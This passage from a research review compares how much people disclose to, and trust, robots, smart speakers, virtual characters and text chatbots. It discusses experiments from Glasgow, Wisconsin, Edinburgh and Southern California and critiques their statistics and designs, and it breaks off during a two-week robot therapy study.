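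Schuetzler and colleagues point out that their animated face ran in a loop and did not react to anything the student typed. Such a face gives little sign of paying attention, whereas a relevant reply suggests understanding. A related experiment by Schuetzler, Grimes and Giboney (2018), *An Investigation of Conversational Agent Relevance, Presence, and Engagement*, supports this reading, since people found agents with relevant replies more humanlike and more socially present. If this reading is right, people become careful when an agent appears to understand them, and a face or body matters as far as it adds to that appearance. This would also explain why the livelier face did worse on some of Lind and colleagues' questions.

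Kang and Morie (2013) also found no significant overall difference, in a preliminary report on 294 people who answered questions about lying and other misconduct online. Their animated character had no facial expressions and asked one question at a time, while the text version showed all the questions on one page, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the character. Earlier findings were mixed. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* (2010) cites one study in which people gave more flattering answers to a humanlike interface than to text, but notes that others found little support for such an effect in social surveys.

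Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the virtual interviewer is compared with. It tends to do well against a person, or against the belief that a person is watching, but worse against a voice alone. Kang and Gratch (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, reported that it could get socially anxious people in particular to disclose more. The soldiers who told a virtual interviewer more than they told an anonymous form remain an exception to this pattern, perhaps because of rapport.

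### Typing, word counts and a single meeting

Everyone typed, so typing cannot explain the differences between Pearl and the characters. It does limit how far the result applies to an assistant that people talk to. People may find it harder to say something shameful aloud to a robot than to type it, which would increase Pearl's disadvantage. Or they may find speaking so much easier than typing that the difference disappears.

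The synthetic speech is a more direct problem. A few participants, especially among those in the room with Pearl, were not fluent in English and had trouble following the voice. People who understood less were also more likely to leave answers incomplete. Powers and colleagues adjusted the word counts for how well participants said they had understood, which helps, but one survey item probably doesn't fully measure comprehension.

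Word counts also measure only how much people disclose, not how intimate it is. Judges' ratings, as in Pickard and Roster's experiment, come closer to measuring intimacy. People's answers to the robots and to the characters differed by about ten words, or one short sentence, on a topic that most people can discuss without much shame. Drinking is a more private subject, though perhaps not by much for students. The students Schuetzler and colleagues surveyed beforehand rated their comfort with answering truthfully at 4.67 out of 6 for the drinking questions and 5.16 for the health questions.

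Since these experiments, the way agents converse has changed more than their faces have. Schuetzler and colleagues had to write their chatbots' relevant replies in advance for a handful of topics, but a language model can give a relevant reply to nearly anything a user types. If relevant replies make people guarded, today's text chatbots may have lost some of the advantage that a simple form or a clumsy agent once had in getting people to disclose things. A robot and a chatbot that run on the same model would then differ less than Pearl and its animated copy did. This is a guess based on one experiment with students, and people who use chatbots every day may no longer notice that the replies are relevant.

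The University of Reading's *Digital mental health tools need human touch* (2025) reports an experiment with 75 people in which keeping a human involved in online psychological interviews, even in a scripted role, increased emotional engagement and perceived empathy. But a conversation can feel better without leading people to disclose more, as happened with the people who met Pearl.

Each participant met Pearl only once, so the experiment can't show whether people would have relaxed with it over time. Gratch and colleagues cite work in which patients' answers to a virtual human became more flattering over time, while answers to a text system became less so. The later two-week therapy study, which used a language model in both a robot and a chatbot, measured disclosure across repeated sessions. Experiments at the University of Glasgow had people answer aloud instead of typing, and included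 a smart speaker, which has no face.

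## Talking about oneself to a person, a robot and a smart speaker

*Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments at the University of Glasgow in which people talked about their lives to a person, a small childlike humanoid robot called NAO, and a Google Nest Mini smart speaker. Everyone talked to all three in random order, so the researchers could compare each participant's answers to the three listeners. This makes a difference between robot and speaker easier to detect than in the Carnegie Mellon health interview, where each person met only one interviewer.

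In the first experiment, 26 students answered one question from each listener about their assessments, their money or how they balanced university with the rest of life. The second had 27 participants and the third had 61, all native English speakers, and each listener asked two questions. The second experiment added family and romantic relationships to the topics, and the third added physical and mental health. Software assigned topics to listeners at random.

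One of the researchers, Guy Laban, was the human listener in all three experiments. He also secretly operated both machines from outside the soundproof recording room, pressing buttons that played scripted questions. In person he followed the same script and stayed silent while people answered, though he nodded and gestured naturally. NAO looked at participants and appeared to breathe, and in the third experiment it also nodded every few seconds. The smart speaker could respond to answers only by saying things like "I understand".

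| Measure and experiment | Robot | Smart speaker | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer, first | 96.5 | 90.2 | 131.7 |
| Words per answer, second | 46.2 | 47.0 | 88.7 |
| Words per answer, third | 85.8 | 84.5 | 127.2 |
| Felt disclosure (1 to 7), first | 3.30 | 2.84 | 3.76 |
| Felt disclosure (1 to 7), second | 3.87 | 2.97 | 4.12 |
| Felt disclosure (1 to 7), third | 3.26 | 2.98 | 3.63 |
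| Voice pitch (Hz), first | 213 | 198 | 203 |
| Voice pitch (Hz), second | 233 | 212 | 214 |
| Voice pitch (Hz), third | 268 | 211 | 212 |

People's answers to the robot and the smart speaker were almost the same length in every experiment. Their answers to the person were around 40 words longer. This difference was significant in the second and third experiments but not in the first, where the length of answers varied enormously.

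No single experiment rules out a modest effect of the robot's body on answer length. In the third, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 24 more words said to the robot to 22 more said to the speaker, roughly a quarter of an answer either way. But averaging the three estimates, weighted by their precision, gives a difference of less than one word, with a margin of about seven. A large effect on the length of short answers is therefore unlikely.

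This differs from the health interview, in which people typed less to a robot than to an animated character. It also differs from the survey experiments in which people disclosed more to a voice alone than to a face, since NAO has a face and the smart speaker doesn't. The topics may explain some of these differences. Most people can talk about hobbies or budgeting without much fear of being judged, and even the mental health question was about habits for looking after oneself. Laban and colleagues report the effects of listener and topic separately, so we can't tell from their results whether the robot encouraged people to talk about easy subjects but inhibited them on hard ones.

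### What "embodiment" means in the abstract

The abstract of *Tell me more!* reports that "agents' embodiment influences disclosure quantity and quality". This is consistent with the word counts because the "agents" include the human, and the influence on quantity is the gap between him and the two machines. His body differed from NAO's, but he could also understand what people told him and remember it afterwards, so the gap can't be attributed to his body. Laban and colleagues state in the discussion that the physical difference between the robot and the smart speaker did not change how much people disclosed to them, so citing the abstract as evidence that a robot's body makes people disclose more is a misreading.

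They also conclude that embodiment affects disclosure more than the topic does. Their main test combined nine measures, including the length of what people said, how much they felt they had disclosed, sentiment and several properties of the voice. The listener had a significant effect on this combination in all three experiments. The topic had no significant effect in any of them, although it only just missed significance in the third (p = 0.051). But the topic seems to matter more than whether the listener is a robot or a smart speaker. In the third experiment, people said 29 more words about their relationships than about their health, while the amounts they said to the robot and the smart speaker differed by about one word.

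The claim about quality is based largely on people's voices. People spoke at a higher pitch to the robot than to the smart speaker in all three experiments, and at a higher pitch than to the person in the second and third. Laban and colleagues suggest that NAO's childlike body and high voice prompted this, much as adults raise their pitch when they talk to children. The higher pitch shows that people adjusted to the robot, but not that they gave more personal answers.

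The size of the change in the third experiment, about four semitones, is also a little suspicious. It is far larger than in the other two, and this experiment was the first in which NAO nodded while people spoke. NAO's joints are noisy, and although the researchers kept the robot away from the microphone, filtered the recordings and checked a sample of them, some motor noise may still have affected the measurements. The nodding may equally have made people respond to NAO more as they would to a child.

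### Feeling that one has said more

Participants also rated how much they had disclosed to each listener in a ten-item questionnaire. They gave the robot a higher score than the smart speaker in all three experiments, but the difference was significant only in the second, where it was 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. In the third it was 0.27 points, with an interval that just reached zero. People probably feel that they tell a robot slightly more than a smart speaker, even though they don't give it longer answers.

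Laban and colleagues think memory may explain the gap. In the second experiment, people rated all three listeners at the end of the session, so their impression of each listener could have affected their memory of what they had told it. They had also rated the robot as better able to sense and feel than the smart speaker. In the third experiment, people filled in the questionnaire straight after each conversation, and the gap was much smaller. This fits the explanation, although the participants and the questions had changed too. In the first experiment, people also gave their ratings at the end, but the gap of 0.47 was not significant.

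Alternatively, people may have judged their disclosures correctly and told the robot more personal things in the same number of words. We can't tell from these experiments, because nobody rated how personal the answers were.

Laban and colleagues write in one place that felt and measured disclosure differ, and in another that they align relatively well. Both statements are defensible. People said more to the person than to the machines and knew it, so the two measures agree on that comparison. They differ when one compares the robot with the smart speaker, which is the comparison that matters for the effect of a body. A researcher using only the questionnaire in the second experiment would have concluded that people disclose more to robots than to smart speakers.

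The mismatch also matters for privacy. In the second experiment, people felt they had told the smart speaker considerably less than the robot, but they spoke just as many words to it. If people rely on that feeling when they decide what to worry about or delete, they may underestimate how much a voice assistant has recorded.

### A smart speaker cut off from Google

In these experiments, the researchers disabled the Nest Mini's microphone and Wi-Fi and used the device to play speech from a tablet. They told participants that the lab had developed its software, that it had no connection to Google and that its Wi-Fi was not working.

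This protected participants' privacy, but it also removed an ordinary reason for caution, since people may hesitate to discuss a relationship in front of a device linked to Google. People might have said less to a normal Nest Mini. They would then have said more to the robot than to the speaker because of who ran the speaker, not because the robot had a body. A commercial robot that sends recordings to its manufacturer could make people just as cautious, or more so if it has cameras. The finding of equal word counts therefore applies best to two machines that people believe are private.

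The researchers also reassured participants that both machines worked by themselves and that nobody would actively listen to what was said to the machines, unless the sound stopped or the participant signalled through the window. Everyone knew that the lab was recording the conversations for later analysis. Participants said less to the machines than to the person, who was obviously listening. If fear of judgement had been the main influence on how much they said, they should have said more to the machines.

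Laban and colleagues explain this through reciprocity: people look for signs that a listener is involved and say less when they don't find them. That is plausible for everyday topics. But in the third experiment NAO nodded to seem more like the human listener, and people still said no more to it than to the smart speaker. Perhaps a nod every few seconds, whatever the participant has just said, isn't a convincing sign of understanding.

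### Sorting the same answers by theme

In *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot*, Chiang, Laban and colleagues (2025) went back to the recordings to study what people chose to talk about, which word counts don't measure. They converted each transcribed answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and used software to sort the answers from each experiment into three clusters. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then labelled the clusters. If people talked about different things to different listeners, some clusters should contain, for example, more answers to the robot than to the person.

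None of the nine clusters departed significantly from an even split. The most uneven cluster was complaints about insufficient feedback from lecturers, in which only 3 of 24 answers had gone to the robot (p = 0.093). Chiang and colleagues conclude that people disclose much the same themes regardless of who or what is listening.

The test was unlikely to find a difference in topics between the listeners. The first experiment had asked about academic assessment, student finances and university–life balance, and its three clusters largely matched those questions: lecturers' feedback, financial independence and university–life balance. The design divided the questions evenly among the listeners, so the answers would be evenly divided too, as long as people answered what they were asked. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the set questions may have limited what people talked about. A study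 would have to let people choose their own subjects to find out whether a listener's body affects that choice.

They also used three language-processing methods to measure how similar in meaning the answers to different listeners were within each cluster. They took a score above 0.5 to mean that the answers were more similar than chance. Two of the methods gave scores between 0.79 and 0.94, but the third gave scores between 0.27 and 0.49.

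These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Some methods give high scores to almost any two passages of ordinary English, so 0.9 might mean very little, and 0.3 might be normal for two people answering the same question. The useful baseline would be the similarity between answers given to the same listener. If two answers to the robot were no more alike than an answer to the robot and one to the smart speaker, that would be decent evidence that the listener made no difference. Even then, two answers can share a theme and most of their vocabulary while one is far more intimate than the other.

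### Ten video calls with Pepper

All three Glasgow experiments involved a single session, and most participants had never encountered a robot before. *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023) followed 39 adults in Britain who each talked to Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, ten times over five weeks. About half answered questions about everyday topics such as work, friendships and mental health, and the rest answered similar questions framed around the COVID-19 pandemic.

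The conversations took place over Zoom, so Pepper was not physically present. A hidden operator again chose its lines from a fixed list, which included "I am sorry to hear that" for bad news and "That's amazing" for good. Pepper asked three questions in each session. The researchers randomized the order of the topics to separate the effect of time from the effect of moving on to more interesting subjects.

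Answers grew by about five words per session (interval 3.5 to 6.5). On the fitted trend, they lengthened from about 46 words in the first session to about 90 in the tenth. People also felt that they were disclosing more, though their ratings rose by only 0.07 points per session on the seven-point scale. They came to see Pepper as warmer, more competent and more comforting, and they reported slightly less loneliness over the weeks. Their mood was better after a conversation than before it.

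The pandemic questions didn't change how much people disclosed, but the group that answered them reported more stress. Laban and colleagues take this as a sign that what a robot talks about can affect how people feel. They may be right, but they didn't measure stress until the fifth session, so the two groups could have differed from the start.

The same group then repeated the study with people who might have more need of a listener. Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, recruited 40 informal caregivers, who look after a relative or friend without pay and often hide their own worries from that person. Of these, 34 completed the study. Their answers lengthened by 6.6 words per session, faster than in the earlier study, and they too reported less loneliness over time. Their stress was lower halfway through than before the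 first conversation, and still somewhat lower at the end, but the burden they felt from caregiving did not change.

After the ten sessions, the caregivers also reported accepting their situation more, viewing it more positively and blaming other people less. These were three of the nine coping strategies tested, and their p-values (0.024, 0.045 and 0.047) would not be significant after a standard correction for running nine tests. Laban and colleagues did not analyse what the caregivers said, so they can't tell whether people opened up about caregiving or just talked for longer about other things, such as their weekends. They cite research linking longer disclosures with more intimate ones, but this is only indirect evidence.

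### Would a voice have done as well?

Neither long study had a comparison group. People may have said more because they were getting attached to Pepper, or because they had learned that it would wait and never interrupt. They may have become more comfortable on camera, or worked out that researchers studying conversation wanted long answers. Any of these could happen with a smart speaker or a patient stranger on the phone. Comparing each person with their own earlier sessions shows that something changed over time but, as Laban and colleagues acknowledge, not that the robot caused it.

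They nevertheless suggest that a body may matter, because earlier studies of chatbots had found the opposite trend. In one of these, by Croes and Antheunis, people talked to a chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Participants reported weaker feelings of friendship as time went on and described the chatbot as predictable after the first session. But Mitsuku had to produce its own replies and could misunderstand people, whereas a human operator listened to Pepper's users and picked a suitable response. Better replies, rather than a body, could therefore explain why people warmed to Pepper but tired of Mitsuku.

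The sessions ran on Zoom, so the researchers could easily have added a fairer comparison by switching off Pepper's picture for half the participants and keeping the voice, script and operator the same. If those participants' answers had also grown by five words per session, the growth would have come from repetition rather than from the sight of a robot. Testing physical presence would have needed a third group in the same room as Pepper, which is much harder to arrange for ten sessions, especially during a pandemic.

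## Trust in the same assistant as text, as a voice and as a robot

In the Glasgow studies, people talked to machines whose lines a hidden operator chose from a script. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT writes its own replies on almost any subject, and many people use it in a chat window before they meet it elsewhere. A body might matter less for such an assistant because users can judge it by its answers, or it might matter more because a fluent, relevant reply from a robot that looks at the user could be more convincing than a stock phrase.

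Kim, Lee and Mutlu at the University of Wisconsin–Madison connected the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to a chat window, a voice and Pepper, the humanoid robot that people in the longer Glasgow studies saw over Zoom (*Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, 2024). Each of the 32 participants had one of four tasks: learning to make a café drink, haggling over a second-hand item, choosing what to pack for a trip, or taking turns with the assistant to invent a story. Everyone did a version of their task with each form, in an order that varied between people, and answered a questionnaire and interview questions after each one.

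### Pepper behind a screen

For the voice condition, the researchers hid Pepper behind a black screen. The hidden robot used the same speech recognition, language model and synthetic voice as the visible one, so the main difference was whether participants could see it. This is a good control because a smart speaker would have changed the voice, sound quality, reply delay and brand along with the body, making it impossible to tell which of these mattered.

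The control is weakened because the order varied, so some participants met the visible robot first and could guess what was behind the screen. One complained that "when you can't see Pepper, it's like, what's going on?" For that person, the voice belonged to a robot they couldn't see rather than to an agent without a body. Such guesses would tend to make the two conditions more alike and hide some of the effect of a body.

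Kim and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forms in likeability, perceived intelligence, human-likeness or lifelikeness. People were more satisfied with text than with the voice, and marginally more satisfied with text than with the visible robot. The researchers attribute this to errors, such as misheard words and replies that began before the user finished talking. Errors were most common with the voice and least common with text.

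The null results are weak evidence that the forms are equivalent. Each task had only about eight participants, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings varied a lot. Oddly, even the humanoid robot didn't score significantly higher for human-likeness than the chat window. Either the sample was too small to show that difference, or people were mostly rating the words, which came from the same model each time.

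Seeing the robot seemed to help people take turns. When Pepper finished speaking, it lowered its arms, tilted its head and moved its gaze. People who could only hear it struggled to tell when to talk. This probably explains why the visible robot produced fewer errors than the hidden one, even though both used the same equipment. A body could therefore make an assistant seem more competent by making it easier to talk to, even if people feel no rapport with it.

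Kim and colleagues did not measure trust or self-disclosure. People wrote significantly more to the text assistant than they said to the voice or the robot, especially when inventing stories, but the extra words were instructions and plot ideas. They had no reason to reveal anything private while packing for an imaginary ski trip. Several participants said that typing gave them time to organise their thoughts, which is enough to explain the difference.

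### "He is watching me"

The interviews bear more directly on disclosure. Four people in the storytelling task felt uncomfortable while Pepper looked at them and waited. One of them reported feeling "no accountability" with the text assistant but more embarrassment with "the robot looking at me in the face". Another reported saying "more random stuff" to the robot because it seemed to need an answer right away.

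The participant who felt embarrassed also thought the robot was so smart that it "might remember this". But the text assistant was the one that left a written record on the screen, which other participants found useful. This person's worry about being remembered evidently depended far more on how the assistant seemed than on what it stored.

For other people, the same gaze was an advantage. One person learning to make a drink wanted to "impress the robot, because he is watching me". In the haggling task, five people said that seeing and physically interacting with the robot made the exchange feel personal and the robot seem more reliable. Three were less willing to negotiate over expensive items with the text assistant, and one of them would have bought a coffee machine from it but not a car.

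These remarks fit the idea that a body can both build rapport and make people worry about being judged, and that which effect matters more depends on the task. But they come from a handful of people in each task, and the storytellers were worried about sounding foolish, not about revealing a secret. The abstract's statement that robots "may induce anxiety" is also based only on interviews. The questionnaire asked people how anxious or relaxed they felt, but as part of a scale meant to measure perceived safety. Kim and colleagues left that scale out of their analysis because they judged its items a poor fit for the concept.

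### Direct tests of trust

Other researchers have measured trust directly, and two teams kept the voice the same while changing the body. *Seeing eye to eye* (Robb, Lopes and colleagues, Heriot-Watt University, Edinburgh, 2023) compared a Google Home smart speaker with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face that can look around and change expression. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) showed online participants a video of either a speaker or a humanoid robot helping a customer plan a holiday.

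In three other comparisons, the voice or the whole product changed along with the body. In *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement*, Biswas and Murray (2026) had people play rock-paper-scissors against Pepper and Amazon's Alexa. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) tested a small 3D-printed robot against ChatGPT's voice mode, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked psychology practitioners to play distressed students and talk to an assistant that either had an animated human body on a screen or was only a voice.

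| Experiment | People | With a body | Without a body | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and colleagues | 31 | Robot head | Google Home | 83.6 against 83.0 out of 100 |
| Haresamudram and colleagues | 785 | Robot on video | Speaker on video | No significant difference |
| Biswas and Murray | 71 | Pepper | Alexa | 4.18 against 3.87 |
| Abu-raddaha and colleagues | 6 | 3D-printed robot | ChatGPT's voice mode | 3.0, exactly neutral between the two |
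| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Virtual human | Voice only | 7.05 against 7.5 out of 10 |

All 31 participants in the Edinburgh study used both machines, which makes the result more informative than if each had used only one. They had a few minutes to put out a simulated fire on an offshore platform by directing drones and wheeled robots through the assistant. The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference in trust of about −2.4 to 3.5 points on the 100-point scale, which rules out anything but a small effect in this setting. However, both machines scored above 80, so the robot had limited room to score higher.

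Haresamudram and colleagues had far more participants but a weaker test. They combined the two bodies with four voices, ranging from basic text-to-speech to a recording of a real person. One voice, a human recording edited to sound robotic, annoyed people so much that the researchers left it out of their main analysis. The remaining sample of about 590 people was large enough to detect a difference of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation between the two bodies.

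They measured trust with two questionnaires. One covered competence, benevolence and integrity, as if the assistant were a person, and the other covered functionality, helpfulness and reliability, as if it were a tool. Neither the body nor the voice had a significant effect on either score, although the effect of voice on trust in the assistant as a tool came close to significance (p = 0.051). People even rated the speaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot, which used lights in its eyes and mouth to show that it was talking.

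However, these participants only watched someone else's conversation. They had nothing at stake, the assistant always booked the holiday successfully, and no robot was in the room with them. The result is good evidence that a robot's appearance doesn't raise trust by itself, but it can't show what happens when people interact with a robot in person.

Only the rock-paper-scissors experiment found a clear advantage for a robot, of about 0.4 of a standard deviation. But it compared Pepper with Alexa, which are different products with different voices, and people had years of news about Alexa to draw on. Players also normally reveal their hands at the same moment, and a smart speaker has no hand, so people have to take its word that it chose fairly. Participants sometimes found Alexa manipulative. That is a sensible reason to trust it less in this game, but it wouldn't apply to an assistant that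 answers health questions.

The two smallest studies add little to the estimate of an effect. In *Botson*, the robot had an artificial-sounding voice and users had to press a button to start a conversation, while ChatGPT sounded natural and users could just start talking. The six participants, who were solving a crossword, found ChatGPT more helpful (4.33 against 2.83 out of 5) but had no overall preference about which to trust for correct answers. The lack of a preference is still mildly interesting because *Botson* starts from the premise that voice assistants have a "trust deficit" that a body could fix.

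Wen and colleagues report only averages for their ten practitioners, with no statistical test. The voice scored a little higher than the virtual human for trust and for how well the conversation addressed the person's concerns, but half a point on a ten-point scale could easily be chance in a group that small. The practitioners were also acting, so they had no secrets of their own to protect.

The tests that kept the voice constant found no effect of a body on trust, and the test that did find one changed much more than the body. This agrees with the meta-analyses of robots in the room and on screens, which found little average effect on acceptance or trust. But all these tests measured what people thought of the assistant after brief contact, and differences might take longer to appear. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (2025) reports that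 one kind of intimate disclosure to a robot rose over two weeks.

### Scoring each machine and choosing between them

Robb and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that the robot was potentially trusted more. They base this on a question at the end of the session, when participants had used both machines, about which one they would trust more in an emergency. Seventeen people (54%) chose the robot, seven (23%) chose the speaker and seven (23%) chose neither.

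Their test compared these answers with an even three-way split and found a significant difference (p = 0.04). A more natural test is whether people who had a preference favoured the robot over the speaker. If those 24 people had been equally likely to choose either one, a split at least as uneven as 17 to seven would occur about 6% of the time. The robot probably had some advantage on this question, but the evidence is borderline.

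It remains puzzling that the same people gave the two machines almost identical trust scores. Robb and colleagues suggest that scoring and ranking are different mental processes, or that the final question concerned a narrower kind of trust. A simpler possibility is that a direct comparison draws attention to whatever differs, here the face. People who dealt with the fire equally well through both machines may still feel that the face is a reason to trust one more.

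Five participants found the robot's face reassuring, while others called it distracting or awkward, and one preferred the speaker because "everyone trusts computers". People looked at the robot much more than at the speaker, and they decided which drone or vehicle to send about 0.6 seconds sooner when the robot asked than when the speaker did. This suggests they were more engaged, but it isn't evidence of reliance, because they were making a decision the assistant had asked for, not following its advice.

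If a company doing product research asks customers whether they would trust its assistant more with a face, they may well say yes, even if adding one would not change how much they trust it in use.

### Speaking, typing and being spoken to

Moving from a chat window to a robot also means moving from typing to talking, which may affect privacy even if the body does not. In *Trusting in Machines* (2018), Schroeder and Schroeder stopped 304 people on a street corner near a California university and had them chat with Cleverbot, a phone app that makes conversation. Some people typed and others talked. Independently of this, the app either displayed its replies or read them aloud. Most of the conversation came from a list of harmless questions, such as what the app did for fun.

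The researchers then said they hoped to turn Cleverbot into a personal assistant, and asked which of 12 kinds of access or information people would give it. The list included their location, contacts, home address and credit card number. People who had talked to the app ticked 6.45 items on average, compared with 5.53 for those who had typed. Whether the app spoke or displayed its replies made no difference, and talking rather than typing did not affect how much people said they trusted it.

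Schroeder and Schroeder explain the result with earlier research in which people were more impulsive when they spoke a choice aloud than when they pressed a button. If they are right, the risk comes from speaking aloud, and a smart speaker would pose it as much as a robot would. However, participants only ticked boxes on a survey and didn't hand over any data, so what the experimenters call behavioural trust is closer to a stated willingness to share. Cleverbot was also far less capable than a modern assistant.

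In a much larger trial, by contrast, people who used ChatGPT by text disclosed more than those who used either of two voice versions. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and a language model scored how much information, thought and feeling they disclosed in each conversation.

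The researchers suggest that typing is more private, especially where other people might overhear. That is plausible, and people could also be overheard talking to a robot in a shared living room. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speech, because the two voice versions had special instructions that changed what the assistant said as well as how it sounded. The text version gave more empathetic replies (47% of messages, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one). It also disclosed about as much "personal" information as its users did, and they may have disclosed things because it did.

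The two experiments need not contradict each other. Ticking a box to share one's contacts is a quick decision, which speaking might make more impulsive. Describing one's loneliness takes longer, and a person might do it more freely without speaking aloud. People could therefore grant a robot more permissions than they would a text chatbot, but tell it less about their feelings. None of these studies tested this combination directly, and without a voice-only condition an experimenter would attribute both changes to the robot's body rather than its voice.

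Fang and colleagues found that voice users were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, after adjusting for the time people spent with it. They measured emotional dependence by asking how distressed people felt without the chatbot and how much they needed it. This difference shrank or disappeared with longer daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text.

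Adjusting for time may make voice look better than it is. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, and longer use was associated with greater dependence. If a voice keeps people talking for longer, it could harm them that way, and the adjustment leaves that harm out of the comparison.

Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the study. This link between trust and over-reliance matters for the argument about bodies, but it is only a correlation. Trust may have led people to depend on the chatbot, or they may have come to trust it after depending on it for a month.

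### Virtual bodies and what people expect of them

Even a small picture might affect what people tell an assistant. In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023), 178 people answered questions from a text chatbot, which appeared as a stylised photo of a woman, a drawing of a robot or a plain circle. People gave longer and more detailed answers to the photo than to the drawing or the circle, most clearly when the chatbot asked about their greatest fears.

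This conflicts with the survey experiments in which people disclosed less to an animated face than to a voice alone. But the photo didn't move or react, so it may have seemed friendly without seeming to watch. The robot picture had no such benefit. About 15% of the people who saw it skipped or dodged a question, the highest share of any group, compared with 10% for the photo. In groups of this size, though, the difference is roughly four people.

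Some assistants already have virtual bodies. Companion apps such as Replika, Nomi and Kindroid have avatars or animated figures, and xAI's general-purpose assistant Grok includes an animated character called Ani, according to *If I Can See You*. The study asked 17 people with close relationships to AI companions what would change if the companion appeared beside them through mixed-reality glasses. Twelve considered their companion a close friend and five a romantic partner. The participants kept photo diaries for three weeks, and the researchers added a companion to the photos to help them imagine this.

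Several participants expected to reveal more. One said that hearing and seeing the companion would bring out "some of my secrets", and others thought a human-sized body would encourage them to share their thoughts or trust the companion. One imagined following its directions without question, even towards a hazard. Another thought the privacy risk was worse than the emotional one, because disclosed information could be used for blackmail long after the feelings had faded.

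These predictions are weak evidence about what people would do. None of the participants had met the embodied companion they were describing, and all had volunteered from online communities for people who already use AI companions. The interviewers also asked how a body might intensify particular risks, including privacy risks, which invites people to think of ways it could. People are poor judges even of how much they have just disclosed. In one Glasgow experiment, participants felt they had told the robot more than the smart speaker, though their answers were equally long.

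The specific objections are perhaps more useful than the general forecasts, because they draw on habits that people already have. One participant was happy to message the companion from the bathtub but would never want its body in the bathroom. People might therefore confide less in a companion with a body, simply because they would allow it into fewer places. Others worried that visitors could see the companion and question it. It might then repeat what its user had said in private, but only if other people were able to talk to it.

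People can also imagine more about an assistant that has no body. A practitioner in Wen and colleagues' study liked the voice because it let them "imagine someone they trusted", and some found it better suited to sensitive conversations. Fang and colleagues explain their text result similarly, suggesting that users of a chat window can give the assistant whatever voice and personality they find comfortable. If so, a designer who gives an assistant a face may be replacing a better one that each user had imagined.

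### Putting a current assistant in a robot

Connecting a general-purpose model to a physical body no longer takes much equipment. Botson has a 3D-printed shell, seven motors, two inexpensive computer boards, a microphone and a speaker. Its software sends the user's words to GPT-4o, which returns a short reply and one of five labels, such as "happy" or "serious". The label determines which gesture the robot makes. Almost any model that accepts requests over the internet could replace GPT-4o, so the experiments matter for assistants that weren't designed for robots.

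The models in these experiments are much less capable than those people use in late 2026. Better speech recognition and quicker replies should reduce the errors that made people less satisfied with the talking versions in Wisconsin. The discomfort might not fade, since the participant who worried about being remembered blamed the robot's intelligence. Abu-raddaha and colleagues plan a larger study with a newer model, which could help if they also give the robot and the voice assistant the same voice.

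Researchers running such a study should also ask participants where they think their words go. Biswas and Murray found that people worried more about privacy with Alexa than with Pepper, and linked this to Alexa's lack of a body and its reliance on remote servers. But a robot can rely on remote servers just as much. In the Wisconsin experiment, Pepper's recordings went to Google for transcription and the text went to OpenAI, whether or not the robot was behind the screen. Botson also sends speech to Google, and has a camera that its designers hope to connect to an AI model. Someone who feels safer talking to a robot because it seems self-contained may be sending their words to the same companies as someone talking to a voice alone.

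## Two weeks of therapy exercises with a robot or a chatbot

The Glasgow experiments with a robot and a smart speaker lasted one session each, so they can't show whether people would confide more deeply over repeated meetings, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers at the University of Southern California tested this by giving students daily therapy exercises to do at home for two weeks. The same language model led the exercises through either a small robot or a chat window. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* compares what 14 robot users and 12 chatbot users wrote, and reports that robot users revealed more of their feelings over time while chatbot users revealed less.

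### The exercises and the two machines

The exercises came from cognitive behavioural therapy, which is based on the idea that distress comes partly from unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour that people can learn to change. Therapists often set homework, typically a worksheet, and many patients don't do it.

Each day the students chose one of two exercises. In cognitive restructuring, they picked a distressing thought and questioned it. For example, a student who thinks "I'll fail this exam and everyone will see I'm a fraud" would look for evidence on both sides and ask whether the thought is based on facts or feelings. In the coping exercise, they described a problem, worked out what triggered it and looked for better ways to handle it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 led both exercises, following a short instruction to act as a therapist using the chosen technique.

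The robot, Blossom, sat on the student's desk in a grey crocheted cover. It moved its head from side to side while it spoke, and slowly up and down while it waited, as if breathing. Students had to complete an exercise on each of the first eight days, and could continue or stop during the remaining seven.

Both groups typed their replies into the same web page. The chatbot group only read the model's words, while the robot group heard Blossom speak them before they appeared on the screen. Typing therefore can't explain a difference between the groups, but the robot's voice could, as could its body.

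### Counting intimate replies

Four trained undergraduates coded every reply, which could be one sentence or several. They rated each one as high or low in descriptive intimacy (personal facts), high or low in evaluative intimacy (opinions, judgements and emotions), and active or passive in its engagement with the exercise. The researchers then compared the percentages of replies in each category between each student's first and last days with the machine.

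| Share of replies | Robot, first day | Robot, last day | Chatbot, first day | Chatbot, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High in evaluative intimacy | 27% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| Actively engaged | 84% | 90% | 79% | 69% |

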